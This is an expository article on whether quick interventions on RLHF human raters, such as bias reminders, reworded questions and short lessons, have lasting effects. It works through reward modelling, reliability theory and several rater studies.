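# The durability of short interventions on people who rate AI

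## How human ratings train AI, and why fading interventions might matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers pay most of these people, called raters, and also use their judgments to test AI systems. Raters get tired, have prejudices and interpret instructions differently, so researchers have looked for quick, inexpensive ways to improve their judgment, such as a reminder about bias before work starts, a differently worded question or a short lesson.

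One doubt about all short interventions on raters is whether their effects last. If the effect has worn off by the next day, the ratings may reflect a passing state of mind rather than views the rater holds to, and an AI trained on them would learn from that passing state. Whether this is a serious worry depends partly on psychology and partly on what happens to the ratings after they are collected.

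### From a rater's choice to a trained model

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Its appeal is that most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer tactful or helpful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps.

The first step is to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions. A language model trained only on internet text just continues whatever text it is given. When given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, one such model added George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Developers fix this by training the model further on examples of questions with good answers.

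In the second step, raters compare answers. Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply, adapted from an example of Lambert's, tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another first says that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. The rater picks one. On many interfaces, the rater also records how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, although training used only which reply the rater preferred. The preferred reply may be poor or even incorrect, because the rater only judges it against the other one.

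Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small change, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reply's score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

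Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies to the panicking user, and 75 choose the warmer one. The difference in scores that matches this result is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, because σ(1.10) is about 0.75. A fitting procedure finds this difference by minimising the average penalty over the 100 choices, where the penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater picked. The average penalty is 0.56 at a difference of 1.10, 0.69 if the model scores the two replies equally, and 0.63 at a difference of 2, which overstates the preference for the warm reply. A real reward model is fitted to a great many pairs at once, so it learns which features of a text raters tend to prefer and uses them to score replies that no rater has seen.

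The predicted choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 6.10 and 5. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the general point that comparisons can identify only these differences. An intervention that makes raters view both replies more favorably, by the same amount, therefore does not change their comparisons, but one that makes them give warmth more weight relative to brevity does, by reversing some of their choices.

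In the third step, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. The reward model takes the raters' place in this step, so anything that influenced their choices during one afternoon's work can still affect the training long afterward.

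Human ratings are no longer the only feedback used to train AI. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being right. AI models also supply much of the feedback that people once gave, and according to Lambert the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. But the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

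Evaluation uses much the same format as training. On the public site Arena, for instance, users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or call a tie, and the site ranks the models based on these votes. Distorted judgments here would put the wrong model ahead, whether or not anyone trained on them.

### What a rating leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater's condition, so the score depends only on the prompt and the reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual reading, in which each pair of replies has a fixed probability that people will prefer the first, every label is a noisy sample of that probability, and enough labels will average the noise away. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it a strong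 assumption that the interface either does not matter or works well enough to bring out "stable ground-truth preferences". Lambert lists as an open question whether labelling large amounts of preference data shifts the labeller's own preferences.

The data rarely let anyone check whether a rating reflects a settled conviction or a passing mood. A typical dataset holds the prompt, the replies and the choice, often the time of the judgment, and less reliably a code for the rater. It almost never records how long the rater had been working or what they had just been reading. More basically, telling conviction from mood requires the same person to rate the same output on at least two occasions, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that this rarely happens in the most widely used RLHF datasets.

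### Ways of changing a rater's judgment within a session

A session-level intervention is anything done to a rater within one sitting to change how they judge. Hiring different raters does not count, and neither does a course that lasts for months. The main kinds are these:

- Priming brings something to the rater's mind just before a judgment, as when Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, made raters explicitly aware that a tweet was in African American English and found them significantly less likely to label it offensive.
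- Reminders of bias warn raters about known errors of judgment, such as confirmation bias (favouring what fits one's existing view) and anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first figure or opinion one meets), both of which can lower the quality of crowdsourced data, according to Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*.
- Perspective-taking asks raters to judge from a standpoint other than their own, on the theory, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) repeats, that distance from one's own perspective weakens personal bias and emotion.
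- Reworded questions change only what the rater has to answer: Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with wordings meant to encourage one particular way of comparing two paths.
- Information about the AI tells raters what the system is or what will become of their answers, as when Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players in a bargaining game that their choices would train an AI, and those players changed their choices so as to teach it fairness.
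- Short training teaches a method of judging and lets the rater practise it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did when they taught people to calculate a particular measure of a path's quality, gave them feedback on practice items and then had them compare 50 pairs.

Raters can be influenced in a similar way without any deliberate intervention. On subjective tasks, they may change their opinion because of the items they have already seen, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* treats as a form of priming.

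Durability also matters in practice because of how developers buy ratings. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company as running for about six weeks, with a new batch of ratings each week. A rater may work on many separate days during that time. If a lesson's effect lasts for the whole contract, the developer pays for the lesson only once. If the effect is gone by the next morning, the developer has to repeat the lesson every day or accept that the batches will differ.

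### The durability argument

The case against session-level interventions has four premises.

1. Session-level interventions change the ratings that people give.
2. The change soon fades once the session is over.
3. Ratings that reflect a fading state do not express what the rater stably values.
4. A model trained on such ratings will generalise badly, that is, it will do poorly on prompts and in situations that the ratings did not cover.

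The conclusion is that session-level interventions do not improve the signal, even if the ratings look better on the day.

A rater might read a note about dialect on Monday and then pass a tweet they would otherwise have marked as offensive. By Thursday they have forgotten the note, and they mark a very similar tweet as offensive. Someone has to decide which label the AI should learn from. According to the durability argument, Monday's label reflects the note more than the rater's own view, so a model trained on it learns a view the rater does not actually hold.

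The argument accepts that the interventions work in the narrow sense of premise 1, since otherwise there would be no effect to fade. The evidence comes from experiments on raters and people in similar roles. In the most systematic of these, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, each type of intervention had a significant effect in at least one version. However, the subjects judged a vehicle's routes across a simple game map, which is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply to a frightened user.

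Research on AI raters has seldom followed people for long enough to test premise 2, that the change soon fades. Psychologists who study implicit bias try to shift attitudes that they infer from the speed or pattern of people's responses, and in some studies they have tested the same people again later. Other research has followed interventions over weeks or months. Treiman and colleagues found a hint of persistence among people who had trained an AI. When they invited their players back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept to their changed behaviour. Even an effect that disappears overnight might come back every time someone repeats the intervention, carry over to new items, or be one that the rater approves of on later reflection.

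Premise 3 is partly philosophical. It assumes that a person's values can be seen in what stays the same from one occasion to the next, and Ghafouri and colleagues count consistency over time as one mark of a genuine preference. The relevant evidence comes from studies that put the same moral question to the same people twice, and from records of how raters' standards drift during ordinary work. Both indicate how stable judgments are without an intervention, which is the baseline against which a faded intervention has to be compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, however, tried to change only how their subjects turned what they wanted into a choice between two paths, not what they wanted. If an intervention of that sort wears off, the person may have lost a skill or a habit of attention while their values stayed the same.

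Premise 4, the claim about generalisation, concerns machines as much as people. Ghafouri and colleagues support something close to it, writing that judgments constructed on the spot "do not generalize cleanly to new contexts", though they also hold that such judgments carry part of a signal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk address the step from rater to reward model mathematically, working out when a state that many raters share survives averaging and when it cancels out. They did not measure the effect in a working RLHF system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this step more directly, on a small scale, in their experiments on game maps. They fitted reward functions to the altered judgments and checked how well an agent trained on those functions behaved.

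## What it means for a rating to be stable

The durability argument is that because an intervention's effect fades, the ratings do not express what the rater stably values. This follows only if stability is a single property, so that a rating that is unstable in one respect is unstable in all of them. But an effect can be gone by the next morning and still be dependable in other ways.

### Four senses of stability

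Someone who asks whether an intervention's effect is stable may mean any of these:

- Persistence means that the effect is still there later, although nobody has repeated the intervention. It always refers to some period, such as a day or the six weeks of a contract.
- Repeatability means that the same intervention, given again, produces the same judgments again.
- Transfer means that the changed way of judging carries over to new items, raters and settings.
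- Endorsement means that the rater, looking back in an ordinary state, stands by the judgment they gave after the intervention.

A reminder to check a reply's sources could help a rater only while they remember it. They might forget it by Thursday, then judge as well as they did on Monday once somebody repeats it. Reading glasses work in a similar way. Their benefit doesn't persist when the wearer takes them off, but each time the wearer puts them back on, they read the same letters, and read them correctly. The benefit transfers to any other book, though not to a person with different eyes, and the wearer trusts what they read with the glasses over what they guessed without them.

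Repeatability does not guarantee quality, however. Suppose a rater drinks four beers every Friday night and then finds insults milder, by about the same amount each time. Ratings collected only on Friday nights would be consistent, but the rater would reject them when sober. Testing specialists separate reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is whether a score measures what it should. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability, and that including the variation in people's biases in the calculation raises reliability. Sober raters can have the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who would easily pass a retest while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

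A preference can also persist even though the rater would stop endorsing it if they knew what caused it. Suppose a trainer falsely tells a rater that patients recover faster after blunt medical advice. The rater believes it and for months prefers blunt replies to all sorts of medical questions. If they learned that the trainer had invented the claim, they would want to withdraw their ratings. Until then they will endorse those ratings, because they still hold the false belief when they review them.

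A change can also last without transferring. After a lesson built on 20 practice items, a rater may remember the right answers to all 20 for months but rate new items no better than before the lesson.

### Stable over which repetitions?

In educational testing, Lee and Harris define reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. They stress that no definition of a replication is universally correct, so the investigator has to decide what may change from one replication to the next. For a reminder about sources, a replication might mean retesting the same rater on another day without the reminder, which tests persistence, or with it, which tests repeatability. The two retests can give opposite results.

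Generalizability theory makes these choices explicit. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, traces it to work by Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. A facet is any feature of a measurement that could have been different, such as the item or the occasion. According to *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), an investigator first names a universe of generalization, the range of conditions over which the conclusions should hold. The investigator then treats a facet as fixed if only the conditions in the study matter, and as random if those conditions stand in for others like them.

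A developer who plans to give the reminder before every session can treat it as a fixed condition. They want to measure what each rater thinks after the reminder, so it doesn't matter to them whether the effect lasts until the next day. A developer who gives the reminder once, at the start of a contract, needs ratings that generalize to all the later sessions without it. The durability argument assumes the second case, but many interventions are easy enough to repeat before every session.

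When all the data come from one session, nobody can separate a person's lasting characteristics from their condition that day. Rocha and colleagues call the occasion a hidden facet in this case. Lee and Harris add that a reliability figure from a single sitting will therefore usually be too high for an investigator who cares about other days. To reveal this error, Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000), in *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science*, gave eighth-grade pupils the same two science tests on two occasions about a month apart.

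### The parts of a rating

A simple model divides each rating into five parts:

rating = item value + stable part + state + intervention effect + error

Suppose a rater scores a reply from 0 to 100. The reply's item value is 60, the average score that raters in general would give it in their ordinary condition. This rater's lasting fondness for warm replies adds 8 points. A bad night's sleep takes off 5, and a reminder to look for unsupported advice takes off another 4. A moment's inattention happens to add 3. The recorded rating is 62, and nobody could work out the five parts from that number. If the rater compares two replies instead of scoring one, each part is a difference between the two.

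Most of the model comes from latent state-trait theory, which psychologists developed because they never observe a person outside some situation. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* gives the definitions. A person's latent state is the average score they would get in a particular situation at a particular time. Their latent trait is the average score they would get at that time without fixing the situation. Error is the gap between the score they actually got and their latent state. In the notation of Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, the score Y of a person on one occasion is

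Y = ξ + ζ + ε

where ξ is the trait, ζ is the amount by which the situation moves the person away from it, and ε is error. For a given item, ξ covers the item value and the stable part, and ζ is the state. The trait belongs to a person at a time, so it can change. A lasting intervention therefore changes ξ, while one that wears off after the session changes only ζ.

Nacke and Mayer divide the variance of the scores in the same way. The trait's share is the consistency coefficient, the state's share is the occasion-specificity coefficient, and the two add up to the reliability. State variance counts as reliable because a questionnaire can measure a passing condition accurately. A good test of current anxiety should have high occasion specificity, while a good test of general anxiety should have high consistency. Estimating the shares requires measuring the same people repeatedly. In the data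 Nacke and Mayer use, 114 working adults could report up to 20 times over two weeks how "glorious" or "superior" they felt at that moment, and they answered about 11 times on average.

Drift needs separate treatment, because it accumulates over a period of work. The parts differ in when they change and in what averaging does to them:

| Part of the rating | Within a session | Between sessions | Averaging many ratings |
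|---|---|---|---|
| Error | New for every rating | New for every rating | Shrinks as ratings are added |
| State | Roughly constant | Takes a new value | Shrinks only as sessions are added |
| Drift | Moves slowly or jumps | Carries on from where it was | Leaves an average of the standards used along the way |
| Stable part | Constant | Constant | Remains in full |
| Intervention effect | Constant while it lasts | Depends on persistence or repetition | Remains to the extent that the sessions contain it |

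If a rater becomes one point stricter each week, their average over six weeks is 2.5 points below their first week's standard, however many items they rate. Drift also makes ratings from neighbouring days more alike than ratings a month apart. If only the rater's state varied from session to session, any two sessions should agree equally well.

Averaging over sessions removes the effect of a rater's state only if the states vary around the rater's ordinary condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters under lasting strain, whose judgments can remain shifted however many sessions are averaged. If someone always rates after a night shift, adding sessions only measures their tired opinion more precisely.

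### A worked example

Suppose a large group of raters scores the same reply, with no intervention, and their ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from the stable part, 0.2 from state and 0.3 from error. The item value adds no variance because it is the same for everyone.

Two ratings by the same rater in one session share the stable part and the state, so across the group they correlate at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Two ratings by the same rater in different sessions share only the stable part, so they correlate at 0.5. A researcher who knows both correlations can calculate the variance of state as 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the variance of error as 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

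If a researcher averages n ratings by each rater, spread evenly over s sessions, the share of variance that comes from the stable part is

reliability = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2/s + 0.3/n)

Here reliability means how well the average reflects the stable part, so variation in state now lowers it. A single rating has a reliability of 0.5. Five ratings in one session reach 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06), or 0.66, while five ratings in five sessions reach 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.04 + 0.06), or 0.83. Even an unlimited number of ratings in one session cannot exceed 0.71, because the state never averages out. Two ratings on two different days (0.67) are slightly more reliable than five in one session. *The effects of aggregation across and within occasions* (Steyer, 1990) is an early theoretical treatment of this contrast.

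Published consistency coefficients are easy to confuse because papers define consistency differently. Under Nacke and Mayer's definitions, a single rating in this example would have a reliability of 0.7 and a consistency of 0.5. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* leaves error out of the denominator, which would make consistency 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

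A Dutch casino chain collected data much like those in the example when it invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many visitors guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses. Two guesses by the same player correlated at more than 0.8 when entered together and at about 0.5 when entered several weeks apart. Averaging two simultaneous guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18%, and averaging two guesses more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. The players chose their own timing and could talk to each other between guesses, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. The benefit also grew with almost every additional week, which suggests forgetting or some other gradual change in addition to day-to-day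 differences in a player's state.

The casino game had a right answer, so the stable part of a player's guesses was a lasting mistake. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that these personal biases varied about twice as much as the random noise in each person's guesses. Asking one person repeatedly therefore helped little, and even an unlimited number of guesses from one player would have been only about as good as the average of two players' guesses. Stability over time is useful in a rating only if the developer wants to know the rater's lasting view.

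Often the developer wants to know how people in general would judge a reply, and then lasting differences between raters count as error. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* describes a similar case, in which 299 students in clinical training each had three assessors, who each scored them twice. Real differences between students made up about a quarter of the variance, and differences between assessors made up well over half. The published variances imply that one score from one assessor has a reliability of 0.24. Five scores from the same assessor raise that to 0.29, while one score from each of five assessors raises it to 0.62.

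### What an intervention does to agreement

An intervention that lowers every rater's score by 10 points leaves all the correlations in the worked example unchanged, so ratings from sessions with and without the intervention still correlate at 0.5. Generalizability theory therefore has two coefficients, as Rocha and colleagues explain. The generalizability coefficient ignores shifts that all raters share, while the dependability coefficient counts them as error. Only comparing averages can show whether a shared shift has faded.

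More realistically, some raters respond to the intervention more than others. Suppose these differences add a variance of 0.2, unrelated to the other parts, and the effect disappears overnight. Agreement within the treated session rises from 0.7 to 0.75, because the intervention affects all of a rater's ratings that day equally. A developer with data from that session alone would conclude that the intervention made the ratings more reliable. Agreement between the treated session and an untreated one is 0.46. If the developer repeats the intervention and each rater responds as before, agreement between the two treated sessions is 0.58, compared with 0.5 between two untreated sessions. An effect that does not persist can therefore make ratings more consistent from one day to the next, provided it is repeatable.

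An intervention could also make raters more consistent without changing their average rating. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* presents models for this kind of question and applies them to how much smokers' moods fluctuate. In the worked example, a routine that cut the state variance from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise agreement between sessions from 0.5 to 0.59.

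Agreement between sessions can be low even when raters are stable. Rocha and colleagues describe a "reliability paradox" in laboratory tasks that affect everyone similarly. These tasks produce strong experimental effects, but people differ so little on them that their scores are unreliable as a measure of individuals. Suppose training brings raters so close together that the variance of their stable parts falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the state and error variances stay the same. Agreement between sessions falls to 0.17, even though each rater's scores vary no more than before.

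### Why a retest needs hidden repeats and a same-session comparison

Researchers often summarise stability with a single correlation between two sessions. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows that this correlation equals the correlation between people's true scores in the two sessions multiplied by the reliability of the measurement within a session. In the worked example, a true-score correlation of 0.71 and a reliability of 0.7 give a retest correlation of 0.5. Raters whose true scores never changed would also produce a retest correlation of 0.5 if they made more random errors and their within-session reliability was only 0.5. In Groh's simulations, a highly reliable measure (0.9) of something that changed moderately between sessions (a true-score correlation of 0.8) looked about 0.18 less reliable than it was.

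The two explanations call for different remedies. Random error shrinks if each rater gives more ratings, even on the same day, but the effect of a rater's state shrinks only if the ratings are spread over more days. A second rating in the same session would distinguish the two explanations, since the two ratings would correlate at 0.7 in the first case and at 0.5 in the second.

A rater who notices the repeat may try to give the same answer again. The errors in the two ratings are then no longer independent, and Groh shows that this inflates the correlation. If the errors in the worked example correlated at 0.5, same-session agreement would be 0.85 instead of 0.7, and a researcher would estimate the variance of state at 0.35 instead of 0.2. Researchers can reduce the problem by scattering the repeated items among many others and not announcing them. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen,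 Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated an experiment in which people answered the same eight general knowledge questions twice, either immediately or three weeks later, without knowing in advance that they would. They had to give a different answer the second time, so the design is useful for studying averages but not for studying whether people repeat themselves.

### A study for each sense

To measure persistence, researchers randomly divide raters into a treated group and a control group and test both again after a delay. Suppose the intervention is a five-minute lesson about padding, text that makes a reply longer without adding anything. Before the lesson, both groups give padded replies an average score of 70. Immediately afterward, the treated group averages 58 and the control group 68. Two weeks later, they average 62 and 66. The effect is the gap between the groups, which shrank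 from 10 points to 4, so 40% of it persisted. Someone who looked only at the treated group would conclude that two thirds of the effect had persisted, because that group's average was 12 points below its starting score at first and 8 points below it after two weeks.

People's answers change even without an intervention. Second guesses were better on average than first guesses in the casino game, but worse in the original version of the experiment that Steegen and colleagues repeated. Selection can also create a false effect. In the worked example, raters who score a reply 10 points above the average in one session will be only about 5 points above it in the next. If a developer gives the lesson only to the most generous raters, those raters will become stricter even if the lesson is useless.

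A study of repeatability gives the same raters the same intervention twice, separated by a washout period long enough for the first effect to disappear. An untreated session at the end of that period checks that it has, because any remaining effect would be mixed into the second result. The researcher then checks whether the average effect is the same size both times and whether the same raters change the same judgments, since two treated sessions could both show a 10-point effect with different people responsible for it. The benchmark for this consistency is the agreement between two untreated sessions, which shows how often people repeat their judgments without the intervention. This design suits a reminder better than a lesson, since raters may never unlearn what a lesson taught them, although they may stop noticing a reminder after seeing it many times.

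Testing for transfer requires new items and new raters, and researchers must first decide which ones count. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator, Smith, who might want to generalise to college instructors with a PhD in English, while a colleague has other scorers in mind. Both choices are reasonable, but a result that holds for Smith's scorers may not hold for the colleague's. For the lesson on padding, the new items should include long replies whose length is justified and short replies that are still padded. Raters who learned only that long replies are bad will misjudge both. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* uses 24 mental tasks, each given twice, to draw a similar distinction between general ability and strategies that help with only one task.

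To study endorsement, researchers wait until the rater is back in an ordinary state, then show them their own two answers to the same item, one from a treated session and one from an untreated session. The answers should appear in random order without labels, and the rater should be free to accept both or neither. Some pairs should come from two untreated sessions, in case raters just prefer the more moderate answer. For cases like the false claim about blunt advice, researchers can explain the intervention to a random half of the raters before they choose. If the explanation makes many of them abandon the treated answer, their endorsement depended on not knowing about the intervention. This design requires researchers to assume that the ordinary state is the right one to judge from, which is open to dispute.

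Delayed effects are usually smaller than immediate ones, so studies large enough to find the immediate effect often miss them. Suppose the study of padding had 50 raters in each group, whose individual averages varied with a standard deviation of 20 points. The gap between the groups would then have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the immediate effect of 10 points would be statistically significant and the delayed effect of 4 points would not. But the 95% confidence interval for the delayed effect runs from about −4 to 12, so the data are compatible with the whole original effect persisting. The data don't show that the effect faded either, because the 6-point drop also has a margin of error of about 8 points if each rater's scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, the study would need nearly 400 raters in each group.

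Research on averaging a person's two guesses had this problem. An unpublished experiment with 201 people found that the average of two immediate guesses was not significantly better than the first guess (p = 0.09). Steegen and colleagues combined the earlier results, calculated that a reliable test needed 439 people, recruited 484, and found the effect. Before a delayed retest, researchers can also decide the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points. They can then report that the effect has gone for practical purposes only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2.

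## Interventions tried on people who rate AI

Premise 1 of the durability argument is that single-session interventions change the ratings people give. Researchers have tested this on people who compared paths in a game, judged self-driving cars, labelled tweets or bargained over money. Most interventions had some effect, and a few had a large one. Very few researchers brought the same people back to see whether the effect lasted.

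### Teaching people a rule for comparing

A program that learns from people's choices relies on an assumption about how they choose. If that assumption is wrong, the program misinterprets their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to fix this by getting people to choose in a way that matches the assumption.

In their game, a van drives across a map to a destination worth 50 points. Each move on plain road loses 1 point, a coin adds 1, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the game. People first learned these values by playing. They then saw pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long, and picked one from each pair.

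The researchers encouraged raters to judge paths by one of two rules. Partial return counts only the points earned along the path. Regret measures how far the path falls short of the best the van could have done from its starting square. Suppose the van starts six squares from the destination. One path takes it three squares closer over plain road and scores −3 points. The other makes its three moves over squares with coins, scores 0, and leaves the van seven squares away with plain road ahead. The second path is better by partial return because its score is higher. The first is better by regret, because the van can still finish with 45 points after it but with only 44 after the second.

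The researchers tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise on 12 pairs with feedback. The third only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of choices that fitted the rule in the control and treated groups.

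| Intervention | Rule | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lesson, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lesson, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
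| Lesson, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The researchers also tried two new questions in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place. Neither significantly moved people toward the rule it was meant to encourage, and one moved them toward the other rule.

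Showing numbers on screen clearly worked, but a developer could not do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing what people value. The evidence for the other two interventions is weaker than the published p-values suggest, because the statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation although each person made about 50. Suppose two choices by the same person correlate at only 0.1 in whether they fit the rule. Fifty choices from one person then carry about as much information as eight or nine from different people, and the differences in the lesson and question experiments have margins of error of roughly 15 points. The 22-point gain from the lesson in partial return exceeds that margin, but the 10-point gain from the new question and the 7-point gain from the lesson in regret fall within it.

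The researchers also discarded data from 33 of 60 people in the question experiment and 19 of 49 in the lesson experiment, usually because those people failed a comprehension test at the end. In the lesson experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining people in those two groups may have differed for reasons other than the rule.

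The lesson group also answered a different question from the control group. After learning partial return, people said which path had "the highest score so far" instead of which they preferred. Part of the gain may therefore come from the question rather than the lesson.

All of this happened in one sitting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid each person $7.50 for the lesson experiment and aimed for $15 an hour, which implies that a typical person finished the game, the lesson and all 50 choices in about half an hour. In the experiment with two games, people began rating right after learning the second game. The researchers report no later test, so nobody knows whether the lesson's effect would have lasted until the next day.

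The researchers tested whether the lessons transferred to a second game, which had a spaceship instead of a van and different points. People who had learned partial return applied it there, while people who had learned regret did no better than the control group. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people in the regret group found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation. But the control group already followed regret in 73% of its choices without any lesson, which left less room for improvement.

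### Did the lesson change what people wanted?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change only how a person turns their values into choices, not the values themselves (the person's reward function). If so, an effect can fade while the person's values stay the same, which weakens premise 3.

In the game, the claim is true almost by construction, because the researchers gave everyone the same points to care about. They also considered whether the interventions had only taught people the points better. A group that had learned the points better should have fitted both rules better than the other groups, and none did.

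The claim is harder to check for chatbots because raters do not receive a list of points for tact and accuracy. If a lesson leads them to prefer accurate replies over warm ones, it may have helped them express what they already valued or changed what they value, and the ratings would look the same either way.

One result from the game suggests people can follow a rule without accepting it. At the end of the lesson experiment, the researchers asked people how often they agreed that the rule always picked the better path, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The lesson changed behaviour more for partial return, even though people agreed with that rule less.

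Ratings that followed a rule more closely did not always produce a better AI either. An agent trained on the choices of people who had learned partial return did comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the rule. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the value of every move changes both scores equally, so comparing the paths gives no information about that constant. But the constant matters to an agent deciding whether to finish the game, because if each move is worth enough, it scores more by driving forever than by finishing. The researchers had included 72 pairs with paths of unequal length among the 500 to address this, but it seems they were not enough.

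### Telling raters what the AI can do

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that a rater's guess about what an AI will do next affects which behaviour the rater prefers. For example, a rater who watches a car overtake a truck has to guess what the car would do next time. In their model, a rater prefers the first of two paths with probability σ(α(A₁ − A₂)), where A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions on each path are if the AI afterwards behaves as the rater expects, and α sets how closely choices follow the difference.

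In a simplified version of one of their examples, two raters are equally keen for the AI to win but prefer different moves because they disagree about how likely it is to lose. A safe move is worth 0, and a risky move leads to a later stage where the AI either wins 1 point or loses 1. If a rater thinks the AI will lose with probability p, the risky move is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. With α = 1, a rater who puts p at 0.2 values the risky move at 0.6 and prefers it 65% of the time, while a rater who puts p at 0.7 values it at −0.4 and prefers it 40% of the time.

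To test this on people, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely. A second group saw a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group.

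People who had seen the crash chose more cautious driving than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person from the good-driver group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers those were, so the result could partly reflect that selection.

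The two groups judged the same clips after being led to opposite beliefs about the car, so at most one group's belief could be accurate. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an AI moved at random in a maze with cliffs, and how often simulated raters thought it did. When the AI never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.92 after training by raters who knew this, and 3.47 after training by raters who thought it moved at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it earned an average of −7.36 after training by raters who knew this, and −8.45 after training by raters who thought it never did. But when the AI moved at random 10% of the time, raters who wrongly assumed it never did produced a better result than raters with accurate beliefs.

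A lasting effect could be a disadvantage for an intervention like this, because an AI improves during training. A rater who remembers a crash from January may still be too cautious in March, when the car no longer crashes. Dandekar and colleagues suggest periodically showing raters the AI's latest behaviour so that they replace their old beliefs. They also warn that a developer could hide an AI's failures to get better ratings, and recommend choosing clips that represent its actual behaviour. They did not test how long the effect of a single video lasts.

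### Telling raters who wrote a text

Years before RLHF was widely known, Sap et al. gave raters information about a text's author rather than about an AI. Classifiers trained on a widely used set of labelled tweets marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers suspected that the original raters had misread the dialect.

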